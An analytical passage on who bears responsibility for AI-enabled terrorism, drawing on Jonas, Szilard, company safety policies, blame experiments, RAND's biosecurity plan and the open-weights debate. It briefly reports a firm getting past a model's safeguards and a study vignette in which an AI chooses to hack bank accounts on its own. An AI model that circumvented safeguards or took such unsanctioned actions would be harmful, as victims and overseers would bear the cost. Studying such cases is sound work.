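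The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), argued that when a great deal is at stake, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one, because humanity can do without a hoped-for improvement but cannot recover from its own ruin. Ehni quotes his central command to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". A million deaths would not threaten that permanence, so a follower of Jonas need not rule out the release. They would still give the possible attack more weight than its 100 expected deaths suggest, and would want a much better reason for the release than a modest gain in lives.

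The answers differ more sharply if the attack would kill all eight billion people. A 1 in 10,000 chance then means 800,000 expected deaths. A cost-benefit analyst who counted only those deaths could accept the gamble for a technology that saved a million lives. Jonas would refuse, because he thought nobody had the right to risk humanity's existence for an improvement. He allowed such a gamble only to avert a comparable disaster.

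*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* describes a position between the two, which John Weckert and James Moor defend. Most people think it is worse to drown a child than to fail to save one, so Weckert and Moor give extra weight to the risk of harming others. If each death caused counted as three, the 100 expected deaths would cancel out the 300 lives saved. But a developer whose product helps a murderer has not killed anyone directly, so it is unclear how much of the extra weight should apply in that case.

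*Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the philosopher Steve Clarke doubts cost-benefit analysis needs any such supplement, since a competent analyst already counts plausible, serious risks. He has a good point when somebody can measure the probability, but nobody can measure the 1 in 10,000. *Dual-use decision making* quotes Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid as multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, but even they call the method crude and grade the probability as low, medium or high. If the developer's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the expected deaths could be 10 or 1,000, so the release that saves 300 lives could be clearly right or clearly wrong.

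A rule of caution can settle such a case, but *Addressing the risks of dual use research* objects that it often gives little guidance. People who want to release a medical technology can also forecast harm, by predicting that patients will die without it. Jonas's rule is most useful when only one of the forecast harms is irreversible for everyone. For smaller harms, a rough comparison of harms and benefits is probably the better guide, with a duty of care as the minimum.

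### The attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard tried to act on a forecast of harm before most of his colleagues believed it. In 1933 he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. He patented the idea and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not yet know which element would work. When he heard in January 1939 that Hahn and Strassmann had split uranium, he saw that uranium might work if each split released spare neutrons.

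Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, who had just come to Columbia University from Italy, to keep the matter private. Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said perhaps ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. For Fermi that meant playing down the possibility, but Szilard thought they should assume the worst would happen and take precautions, which is the rule Jonas published forty years later.

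On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was probably doing the same experiments. He warned that the work might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and raised the idea of withholding results. Joliot-Curie did not reply. In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the spare neutrons at Columbia, and so did Fermi's team. Both groups sent their papers to the Physical Review and asked the journal to delay printing them. Fermi disliked secrecy in science but agreed to go along with the majority.

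Nature published the Paris group's report of the neutrons on 18 March. The average number of neutrons that each split nucleus releases was still unpublished, and Szilard's friends tried to keep it that way. Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose withholding it, and leading British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because a news service had already told the American press about related work in Washington. On 22 April they published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons. The real figure is closer to 2.5, but either is enough to make a chain reaction plausible. The Columbia papers came out the same month. Within days, German physicists had written to their government about the military uses of uranium.

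After the war began, secrecy became easier to arrange. In 1940 the Columbia physicists had measurements which suggested that very pure graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. Szilard wanted to withhold them, and Fermi lost his temper but again gave way. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from graphite that was probably impure, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was always scarce. Historians disagree about how much this error mattered, but the Columbia figures might have corrected it. In June 1940, however, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of element 93, which pointed the way to plutonium, and British scientists protested. American physicists then set up a committee under Gregory Breit that reviewed papers on fission before journals printed them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists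 had stopped publishing on fission, concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Szilard foresaw the danger because he had special knowledge from five years of thinking about chain reactions. Yet Fermi, who knew the physics at least as well, put the chance of a chain reaction at one in ten. A danger can therefore be foreseeable to one expert and look remote to another, which makes it hard to say what a reasonable developer would have noticed. Szilard's foresight also didn't prevent the weapon. By the summer of 1939 he was urging the American government to take up the research because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first.

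The case is also strong evidence that a developer's restraint may achieve little unless others cooperate. Columbia's restraint lasted about a month after a single group declined to join, an example of the unilateralist's curse with very few parties. Restraint worked better when the physicists shared an enemy and a committee made the decisions. Ehni reaches a similar conclusion about biology. He treats the duties to stop dangerous research and to withhold results as "imperfect", Immanuel Kant's term for duties, such as helping others, that leave room for judgement about when and how to act. He thinks these duties are too demanding for a single scientist or editor, and that scientists and public authorities should set up joint bodies to take on most of the responsibility.

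### Acting before the consequences are clear

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), identified a difficulty for anyone with a duty of foresight. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

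Research with dangerous viruses has met the same difficulty. By 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. *From Cases to Capacity?* (Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout, 2014) describes how an American advisory board recommended that the teams leave some details out of their papers. But the experiments, funded by the American government, were already finished, so only publication was left to debate. Edwards and colleagues also report that scientists seldom see such choices as dilemmas. They tend to be unaware of the danger or to treat it as somebody else's concern. Joy put this down to the "rapture of discovery", in which inventors do not stop to consider where their work is leading.

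The Collingridge dilemma excuses developers who looked carefully and missed something, but not those who never looked. Ehni includes the effort to predict among the things a scientist may be responsible for. Developers can also take precautions without a detailed forecast. The royal commission could not have predicted motorway suburbs, but it could have worked out that fast, heavy machines would hit people. Likewise, an AI developer cannot know who will misuse a model, or how, but it can test whether the model gives good answers to questions a weapon-maker would ask.

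Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. For an AI developer, this is a reason to begin with hosted access and publish the weights only after seeing how people use the model. But a hosted model also becomes difficult to switch off once hospitals and businesses depend on it, and a year of use by paying customers may reveal little about what strangers would do with an altered copy.

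### Company safety thresholds

Some AI companies have tried to turn foresight into a procedure. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. Under such a policy, the company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon to someone who has only a basic technical education. It decides in advance what safeguards such a model would need, including protection against theft of the weights, and tests its models for the ability as it develops them. If a model has the ability, the company must put the safeguards in place before going further.

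Anthropic can also act when the tests are inconclusive. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not confirmed the need. This is a mild form of Jonas's rule, since doubt counted in favour of precaution.

Thresholds have advantages over relying on good intentions. The company makes the hard decision before it has a finished product and a launch date. Worried staff can point to a written rule. If a company publishes a threshold, passes it and carries on regardless, it cannot plead ignorance, so outsiders can call its conduct reckless. But thresholds work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen and knows how to test for.

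The main weakness is that the company judges itself. It writes the threshold, designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and it has money at stake at each point. Even researchers without a commercial interest find it hard to judge their own work. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* argues that scientists are prone to misjudge its risks and benefits because of bias and limited knowledge, and proposes giving part of the task to more impartial people. Edwards and colleagues note that scientists had publicly flagged only a handful of experiments as open to misuse, and expect this to add to doubts about whether scientists can police themselves.

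Companies' public statements give little reason to trust them more. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost no company in the sample acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which experts rated among the most severe risks. The study leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Still, the public cannot check a company's private judgement about a danger the company does not name.

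### "If I don't, someone else will"

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The change rests on an old argument about whether refusing to do something is pointless if others will do it anyway.

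The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job in chemical and biological weapons research. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone equally capable would otherwise take the job. If only consequences matter, it is hard to explain what is wrong with accepting it.

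In Thomas Douglas's example of a flu experiment, going ahead means an expected loss of 2,500 lives if nobody else would do the experiment. Douglas notes that in practice somebody else often might, so the scientist is only exchanging one gamble for another. If there is a 90 per cent chance that another team will do the same experiment with the same results, refusing prevents only a tenth of the loss, or 250 expected lives. In general, if q is the chance that someone else acts, the effect of one's own choice shrinks to (1 − q) times its original size. The loss never becomes a gain, because the rival would have produced the benefits as well as the harm.

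To argue that its model would do more good than harm, a developer has to show, for instance, that the model would be safer than a rival's and would keep the rival's off the market. That might be true if Anthropic's models drew customers and talent away from a careless competitor. But a second powerful model usually adds to the first without replacing it, and it may push the competitor to hurry. Other arguments for staying in the race include the chance to study the most capable systems and to influence government rules. These arguments are reasonable, but they are also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its products.

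Glover noticed that the argument also misleads when a harm is divided into small shares. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could detect. Glover concluded that a share of a harm still counts, even when nobody could notice it by itself. AI companies can be in the same position. If each speeds up the race only slightly, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they may leave no time to build safeguards. They may also all prefer a joint pause but never get one, because each is waiting for proof that the others will stop.

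A conditional pledge can be a sensible response to that problem. Szilard's colleagues would have gained little by withholding their papers for years while physicists in Paris published everything, and an unconditional promise is of little use if a company would break it under pressure. But a condition helps others to cooperate only if they can tell when it has been met. "We will pause if these named competitors do, and an outside body confirms it" would give a rival a reason to stop. A condition that depends on having a significant lead encourages the rival to catch up instead. If the company also decides what counts as significant, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its word.

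The argument is most plausible for pausing development, which costs a company a great deal and may achieve little if its competitors continue. It is much less plausible for publishing a model's weights, since a company can keep developing the model without releasing them. It hardly applies to cheap safeguards, such as a filter that would stop most dangerous requests, because a company can install one just as easily whether or not its competitors do.

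## The case that users, regulators and others share the responsibility

Someone can agree that a developer should install a cheap filter and still think that a mass murder is mainly the murderer's doing. On this view, preventing it is mainly a job for governments and the people who guard laboratories, networks and supplies. Supporters of this view point to the attacker's free choice, the nature of general-purpose tools, and the powers that only governments have.

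### The free and deliberate wrongdoer

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the argument from free choice its standard form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are dying out, a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not, even though the fire would not have happened without the cigarette. The second man is an intervening agent, a person whose free and deliberate act comes between someone else's contribution and the resulting harm.

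If a company releases an AI model and a stranger chooses to kill people with its help, then by the same reasoning the stranger caused the deaths, and the company supplied only one of the conditions for them. This keeps blame from extending past the attacker to the developer, the chip maker, the power company and the university that taught the engineers. The argument also treats the attacker as a person who could have chosen differently. Most people seem to share the intuition. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes psychological research confirming that when a human act and a natural event both contribute to a harm, people tend to pick out the free and deliberate act as the cause.

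The argument that wrongdoers act freely is a good defence for a car maker whose car a bank robber uses to get away, but a weak one for anyone whose job includes guarding against wrongdoers. A night watchman who falls asleep cannot excuse himself by saying that the burglars acted freely, since he was hired to guard against people who do. Hart and Honoré accepted this, and treated giving others the opportunity to do harm as a separate ground of responsibility for those who should have guarded against it. Whether developers are more like the car maker or the watchman depends on what they know and what they can reasonably prevent.

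Responsibility also depends on how specific the seller's knowledge is. A shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man shouting that he will burn down his neighbour's house has made a foreseeable crime easy. The shopkeeper has done something wrong, even though the customer is fully guilty of the arson. Every petrol station owner knows that a few customers may be arsonists, but not which ones. An AI developer with millions of users is usually in the same position. Such general knowledge hardly obliges a seller to stop selling, because nearly all the customers are innocent. It can oblige the seller to take precautions that suit a crowd of strangers, such as refusing a few kinds of request and watching for warning signs. How much precaution is reasonable depends on how much harm one customer could do, which is why dynamite is much harder to buy than petrol.

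### Whether a general tool is neutral

People often say that a tool is neither good nor bad until somebody uses it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which an AI model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get into a company's computers. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. If the developer makes the model strict enough to stop the fraud, it will also refuse marketers' requests. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

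Persuasive emails are a favourable example, because the innocent uses vastly outnumber the criminal ones. Requests about biology vary more. Millions of people might ask how vaccines work, but only a very small number have an innocent reason to ask for help making a pathogen deadlier. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a model which can help with legitimate virology can probably also help with harmful experiments. A developer therefore has to give up some usefulness to reduce the risk. Some functions of a general-purpose model are nearly neutral and others are not, and its developer can treat them differently.

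The point about context is also weaker for a hosted model than for an open-weight one. A single request may reveal very little, but the company running the model can look at the whole conversation and the account's earlier requests. Casper thinks that a company using all the available safeguards, including this kind of monitoring, can make a hosted model "not perfectly secure, but very secure against consistent forms of misuse". Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model with extensive access to users' personal information would create new dangers, because attackers could steal the information. That is a good reason to limit what the model can see, but a company can look for patterns of dangerous requests without reading customers' private files. Their argument about context fits open-weight models best, since nobody can monitor a private copy. But the developer of an open-weight model gave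 up the ability to monitor when it published the weights, so it can hardly claim that the lack of context is outside its control.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who described using leading AI systems in the group's operations since 2023. Some of these uses might seem harmless in isolation but together could help the group fight more effectively. None had yet led to the catastrophic mass-casualty attacks that safety researchers fear. The interviews support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a single request is a poor guide to its purpose. They are also a reason for providers to examine requests together, which only providers can do.

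Views about what manufacturers are responsible for can also change. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Today, a car maker that sold a model without seat belts could not defend itself by saying that its cars are harmless until someone crashes. But the change mostly concerned accidents. Even now, few people would blame a car maker when a driver deliberately runs someone over, so the history of the car supports only a limited duty to prevent crime.

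### Powers that companies lack

A company that catches a customer planning an attack can close the account and call the police. It cannot search the customer's home, tap a phone or make an arrest, and few people would want it to. A government can do all of these things, subject to the courts. It can also impose rules on a whole industry, including firms that would not act voluntarily. Voters can remove a government if they dislike its choices about risk and freedom, while a company's customers can only take their business elsewhere.

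AI may strengthen these powers. In July 2026 Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian published a study of AI and terrorism for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. According to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the study, they found that intelligence agencies already use machine learning to search large datasets for suspicious behaviour, movements of money and likely targets. They also warned of the harm to privacy and civil liberties. They think terrorists tend to be conservative about technology. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the previous decade. For attacks like these, ordinary policing matters far more than what AI companies do.

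It is less clear that policing would be enough to stop a biological attack by one person. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) argues that chemical and biological attacks are so complicated that security services should become aware of the planning. It also concedes that no agency can watch "every disgruntled loner", which weakens the first point if AI works as Amodei fears. Complicated plots are visible because they need recruits, purchases and time, and an AI adviser could replace some of the recruits. Police would then have fewer informers, and the company whose model the plotter consulted might be the only outsider to have seen anything, so governments, which have the power to act, may depend on developers to warn them.

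Governments are also slow. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to focus on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it, but they accept that the slow pace of regulation is a problem. If a developer leaves the matter to a government that hasn't yet made a rule and hired people to enforce it, nobody is dealing with it.

### Defending the places where attacks happen

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the model, where an attacker would obtain materials or reach a victim. Restricting who can write emails does little against phishing, while filters that detect suspicious messages, browsers that block malicious websites and staff training do much more. For biological weapons, they recommend concentrating on the purchase of materials, where a seller can check the order and the customer.

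A downstream defence works whatever tool the attacker used. A laboratory supplier that refuses a suspicious order stops the customer whether they learned from a hosted model, an altered open-weight model or a textbook. The safeguards on one company's model stop only the people who use that model. This is probably the best practical argument for spending money on defences other than the developer's, and it gets stronger as more companies make models of similar ability.

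The comparison with phishing has a weakness, however. Engineers improved email filters over decades of constant attacks, each of which did limited damage and showed them what to fix. Defenders cannot learn from repeated catastrophic pandemics in the same way. Sellers who screen DNA orders also need to know what to look for. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences would be insufficient if novel organisms became relatively easy to design, and that efforts to extend the lists could quickly fall behind.

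Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests hinders casual wrongdoers, though they treat this as a modest benefit. But if the main danger comes from angry people of ordinary ability, as Amodei argues, refusals would discourage many of the people who pose it. A determined expert would get past the refusals, but was already capable of an attack.

### Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy

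The idea that protection comes from society at large is older than today's AI models. John Seely Brown, a senior scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid made it central to *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), their reply to Joy's essay. They accused Joy of tunnel vision for looking at where the technology was heading and leaving out the governments, courts, professions, markets and protesters that would push it in other directions. They thought technology and society shape each other, so nobody can predict the effects of an invention from the invention alone.

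Brown and Duguid cited several failed predictions. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer foresaw homes, cars and family rockets running on uranium-235. In 1974 nuclear experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but about 100 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote. Thomas Malthus calculated in the eighteenth century that by 2000 the population would be 256 times as large and food production only nine times as large. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Malthus's error also did harm, because it gave people a reason to treat the poor harshly. Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerating new dangers could likewise make civil liberties seem expendable.

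Genetically modified crops are one case of society changing a technology's course. In the late 1990s, both supporters and opponents thought the crops' spread was inevitable. Then European campaigners secured legal and regulatory barriers, protesters in India attacked seed companies, and farmers uprooted crops for fear that buyers would reject them. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, but dealing with the crops it contaminated was costing the company hundreds of millions.

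Brown and Duguid reply that nothing can self-replicate without a suitable environment, and that people can change the environment. Public health campaigns did so through handwashing, sanitary codes and disease tracking. Computer users can disconnect infected machines, and the networks that spread malicious software can also distribute fixes for it. Laboratories monitor one another, partly because they compete. Brown and Duguid do not promise that any of this will work. They expect new technologies to cause serious damage, but think the step from such damage to the destruction of society is far larger than Joy supposed.

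Their reply is right about prediction in general, but some of its predictions now look wrong. They described computers that could handle ordinary language as always promised but never delivered, and expected robots to lack common sense for a long time. People now hold long conversations with AI models every day. People who extrapolate from a technology can therefore expect too much or too little of it, and social resistance does not always slow it down.

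In the StarLink case, society slowed the technology largely by making its developer pay, a point Brown and Duguid do not stress. If companies had borne none of the cost, the protests might have had much less effect. The farmers could also uproot their crops, but nobody can recall a published model that thousands of strangers have copied, so a response that works over several growing seasons may come too late.

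### Who can do what against a biological attack

In August 2026 the American research organisation RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which divides the work of preventing a biological attack among many parties. The report's lead author, the biologist Steph Guerra, explained on RAND's podcast that it considers events at least ten times the scale of Covid-19. Covid-19 has about 7 million confirmed deaths, so ten times as many would be about 70 million, or roughly a seventeenth of Bostrom's threshold.

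RAND (2026) starts from the premise that no single safeguard is enough and proposes a strategy of nine measures that work together. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including by adding safeguards to open models and creating special platforms for approved users. One expands sellers' checks on biological products and customers. Three are meant to deter attackers by detecting an outbreak early, tracing an attack to its source and responding quickly. The other two detect misuse by monitoring AI models in real time and sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

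The parties involved have different abilities, and each depends on the others for something:

| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Refuse dangerous requests, limit sensitive tools to approved users, monitor hosted models | Know what a customer is buying, or monitor private copies of an open model |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA | Check orders and customers before delivery | Know what a customer has asked an AI model or ordered from a rival |
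| Health agencies | Detect an outbreak early and organise the response | Stop someone from preparing an attack |
| Police and intelligence services | Investigate warnings, make arrests, help to trace an attack | Follow up warning signs that nobody has reported |

Sharing warnings is important because a plotter may deal with several companies and look harmless to each, so the pattern appears only when someone puts the signs together. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of RAND's findings, adds that this takes a central system that no company or agency can provide alone. Health agencies also have a part in prevention, because attackers have less reason to attack if they expect a fast response to limit the damage. RAND therefore counts preparing for outbreaks as a form of deterrence. That might influence a government or an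 organised group, but probably not the kind of loner Rees and Pinker fear.

RAND's own analysis suggests that developers still have a significant role when others share the work. Guerra said in an interview with RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Early detection and tracing might deter such a state. The most useful barriers against small actors with few resources therefore include control over information and materials, which developers and DNA sellers are best placed to provide.

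A developer may owe less when others are doing their part, because its own precautions then achieve less. Suppose that four layers of defence, one of them the developer's, each stop half of the attempts that reach them, and that they fail independently. About 6 per cent of attempts would get through all four layers, compared with 12.5 per cent without the developer's. The developer's safeguards therefore stop about 6 in every 100 attempts from succeeding if the other three layers exist, but 50 in every 100 if they do not. The danger is that a developer does less because it expects others to act, and they don't. These numbers are invented, and real layers would not fail independently, since an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next.

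However, a developer can count only on layers that already exist. RAND calls today's safeguards fragmented and says some of the measures will take years to build. Several would also lose much of their effect if the United States acted alone. Until the measures are in place, the developer's position is closer to the case in which its safeguards prevent 50 attempts.

The strategy would burden people who have done nothing wrong. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that restricting public biological data could slow medical research. Guerra wants legitimate scientists to keep their access to the most sensitive data through a tiered system, which she compares with existing controls on human genome data. Those controls mainly protect the privacy of DNA donors, so they show that researchers can work with restricted data, but not that the restrictions would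 stop an attacker. She also admits that it is very hard to test the risk of an attack from beginning to end, so nobody can yet say how much the nine measures would reduce it.

### The problem of many hands

Dividing the work also makes it easier to avoid. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson objected to blaming only the person at the top, who may have known little, and to blaming everyone collectively, which tends to leave nobody accountable. He preferred to ask what each person contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted differently.

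After an attack that involved AI, the developer could say it broke no law and the government should have written one. The government could reply that only the developer knew what the model could do. A website that hosted an altered copy of the model might say it only stores files, and the DNA seller might say the customer passed the usual check. All four statements could be true, and each party would still have left a gap it could have closed. Thompson's questions help here because they concern each party's own conduct, so blaming someone else does not answer them.

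An attacker's guilt does not reduce the developer's responsibility, because the two have different duties. A user can be wholly guilty of murder while the developer has wholly failed to take reasonable care. Similarly, a watchman who sleeps through a burglary is no less negligent because the burglar is guilty, and his negligence is no reason to shorten the burglar's sentence. The excuses are tempting partly because people imagine responsibility as a fixed sum, so that anything the attacker bears comes off the developer's share. Compensation can work this way, since the victims' losses are a fixed amount and a court may have to divide them among those liable.

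Carro and Lagnado tested how people assign responsibility in such cases. They gave British and American volunteers, recruited online, a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts after dealing with a user. The volunteers rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame. In the first study, 50 people read that the user had only asked the system to make money and that the system had chosen to hack. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causing the losses and the user 42.

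The second study recruited 159 people, each of whom read one of three versions. In one, the user ordered the hacking. In another, the user asked for money and the AI chose the method, as in the first study. In the last, the AI chose both the goal and the method. The average ratings were:

| Version | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
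| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both goal and method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The version in which the user orders the crime is the closest to deliberate misuse. In that version, people blamed the user most, even though the AI carried out the hacking. This fits Hart and Honoré's emphasis on free and deliberate action. People still gave the AI a rating of 62 for causing the losses. The user's and the AI's ratings add up to 144, so people were not dividing a total of 100 between them.

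When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, however, people behaved more as if there were a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. They judged the developer to be a strong cause of the harm, although it was far from the hacking, and they lowered their ratings of the user as a cause, but not of the AI, even though the user's actions were the same. If jurors reason in the same way, naming a developer could make a guilty user look less important, and leaving it out could make the user look more important. Carro and Lagnado make clear that their experiments describe what people think rather than what is right. The story was also about theft, so people might judge a massacre differently.

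In a Delphi survey in late 2025, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Between rounds, they saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The experts gave developers and governing bodies the most responsibility, and judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that the responsible parties therefore have poor incentives, since much of the harm would fall on others.

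Users rank low in the survey partly because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should address it, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. This definition is mostly about prevention, and nobody expects attackers to prevent their own attacks. The survey is therefore compatible with placing all the blame for an attack on the attacker. The definition also combines ability with obligation, so a high rating for developers could mean that they ought to act or simply that they can.

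The experts' estimates of danger need similar care. On average, they put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5 per cent if organisations took no new precautions. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a bad hurricane season can cause losses that large. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

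### How separate mistakes could combine

In October 2026, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. By distributors they mean those who pass models on, a group that tends to be left out of the usual argument between companies and regulators. Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of altered models, is one example. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper describes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

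Several mistakes can together enable an attack even if each might do little harm by itself. For example, a developer might publish a model after inadequate tests, a website might host an altered copy, and a government might never have required DNA sellers to check their customers. If any one of the three had been more careful, an attacker might have failed. The others' mistakes are a poor excuse for any of them, because the attack depended just as much on its own.

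Casper and colleagues count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar figures. An attack just over this threshold would be a mass-casualty attack, but it would fall far short of civilisation-scale harm.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the kinds of harm are fairly easy to predict, because companies and governments already worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. He expects the first very large incident to involve either an open-weight model or a hosted model with poor safeguards. He is more confident about hacking than about biology, where there is less open research and no major incident so far. He said open-weight models tend to trail the best hosted ones by about six months, so one might match the hacking ability of 2026's strongest hosted models by around Christmas.

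If the first major incident came from a hosted model with excellent safeguards, the prediction about the source of an attack would be wrong, and the case for hosting as the solution would be weaker. But after an attack, people would be inclined to say that any model that had helped the attacker had poor safeguards. The prediction is therefore a fair test only if someone defines good safeguards beforehand.

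## The case that wide access is safer than control by a few

People who favour wide access think it is more dangerous for a few companies and governments to hold the most powerful tools than for almost anyone to have them. They point out that nobody can take away private copies of open-weight models, though Casper expects trouble from these models partly because nobody can supervise such copies.

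### The open letter of July 2026

When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration began considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups told the government in a letter that a ban could create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 signatories.

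The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so network defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. With open weights, a bank's security staff can run such a model on their own machines without asking a provider's permission. The argument works best where defenders can act quickly on what they learn, as they often can with software flaws.

The letter also compares open weights to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which supports most of the internet. Outsiders can look for faults in an open model and develop safeguards, while a closed one may fail in ways they cannot detect. But the comparison is imperfect because nobody can read billions of weights line by line, as programmers read source code, although experiments on the weights can reveal a lot. Even public code is not always read carefully. The Heartbleed bug, a serious flaw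 in software that protected a large share of the world's websites, was in public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

Finding a fault also helps only if somebody can fix it. Mindgard took a week to get past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model. It alerted Moonshot but had received no reply, according to CBS News. A fix would not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

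Another argument is that a small number of closed models creates "single points of failure". If thousands of hospitals and businesses depend on one provider, a theft, a fault or a government order can affect them all at once. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes a mild case from the summer of 2026, when American export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after the company disputed how serious a security vulnerability was. Customers running an open model on their own computers would not have lost it. But for the same reason, a government could not have withdrawn an open model that turned out to be dangerous.

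The letter's remaining arguments are that customers who can choose among many models pay less, can keep their data on their own machines and do not depend on a single supplier. These benefits are mostly economic, but competition also limits a developer's power. A company with no rivals could raise its prices or decide which subjects its model will discuss, and its customers would have no other supplier.

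The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule may suit phishing, but for civilisation-scale harm it would mean waiting for a catastrophe before adding protections.

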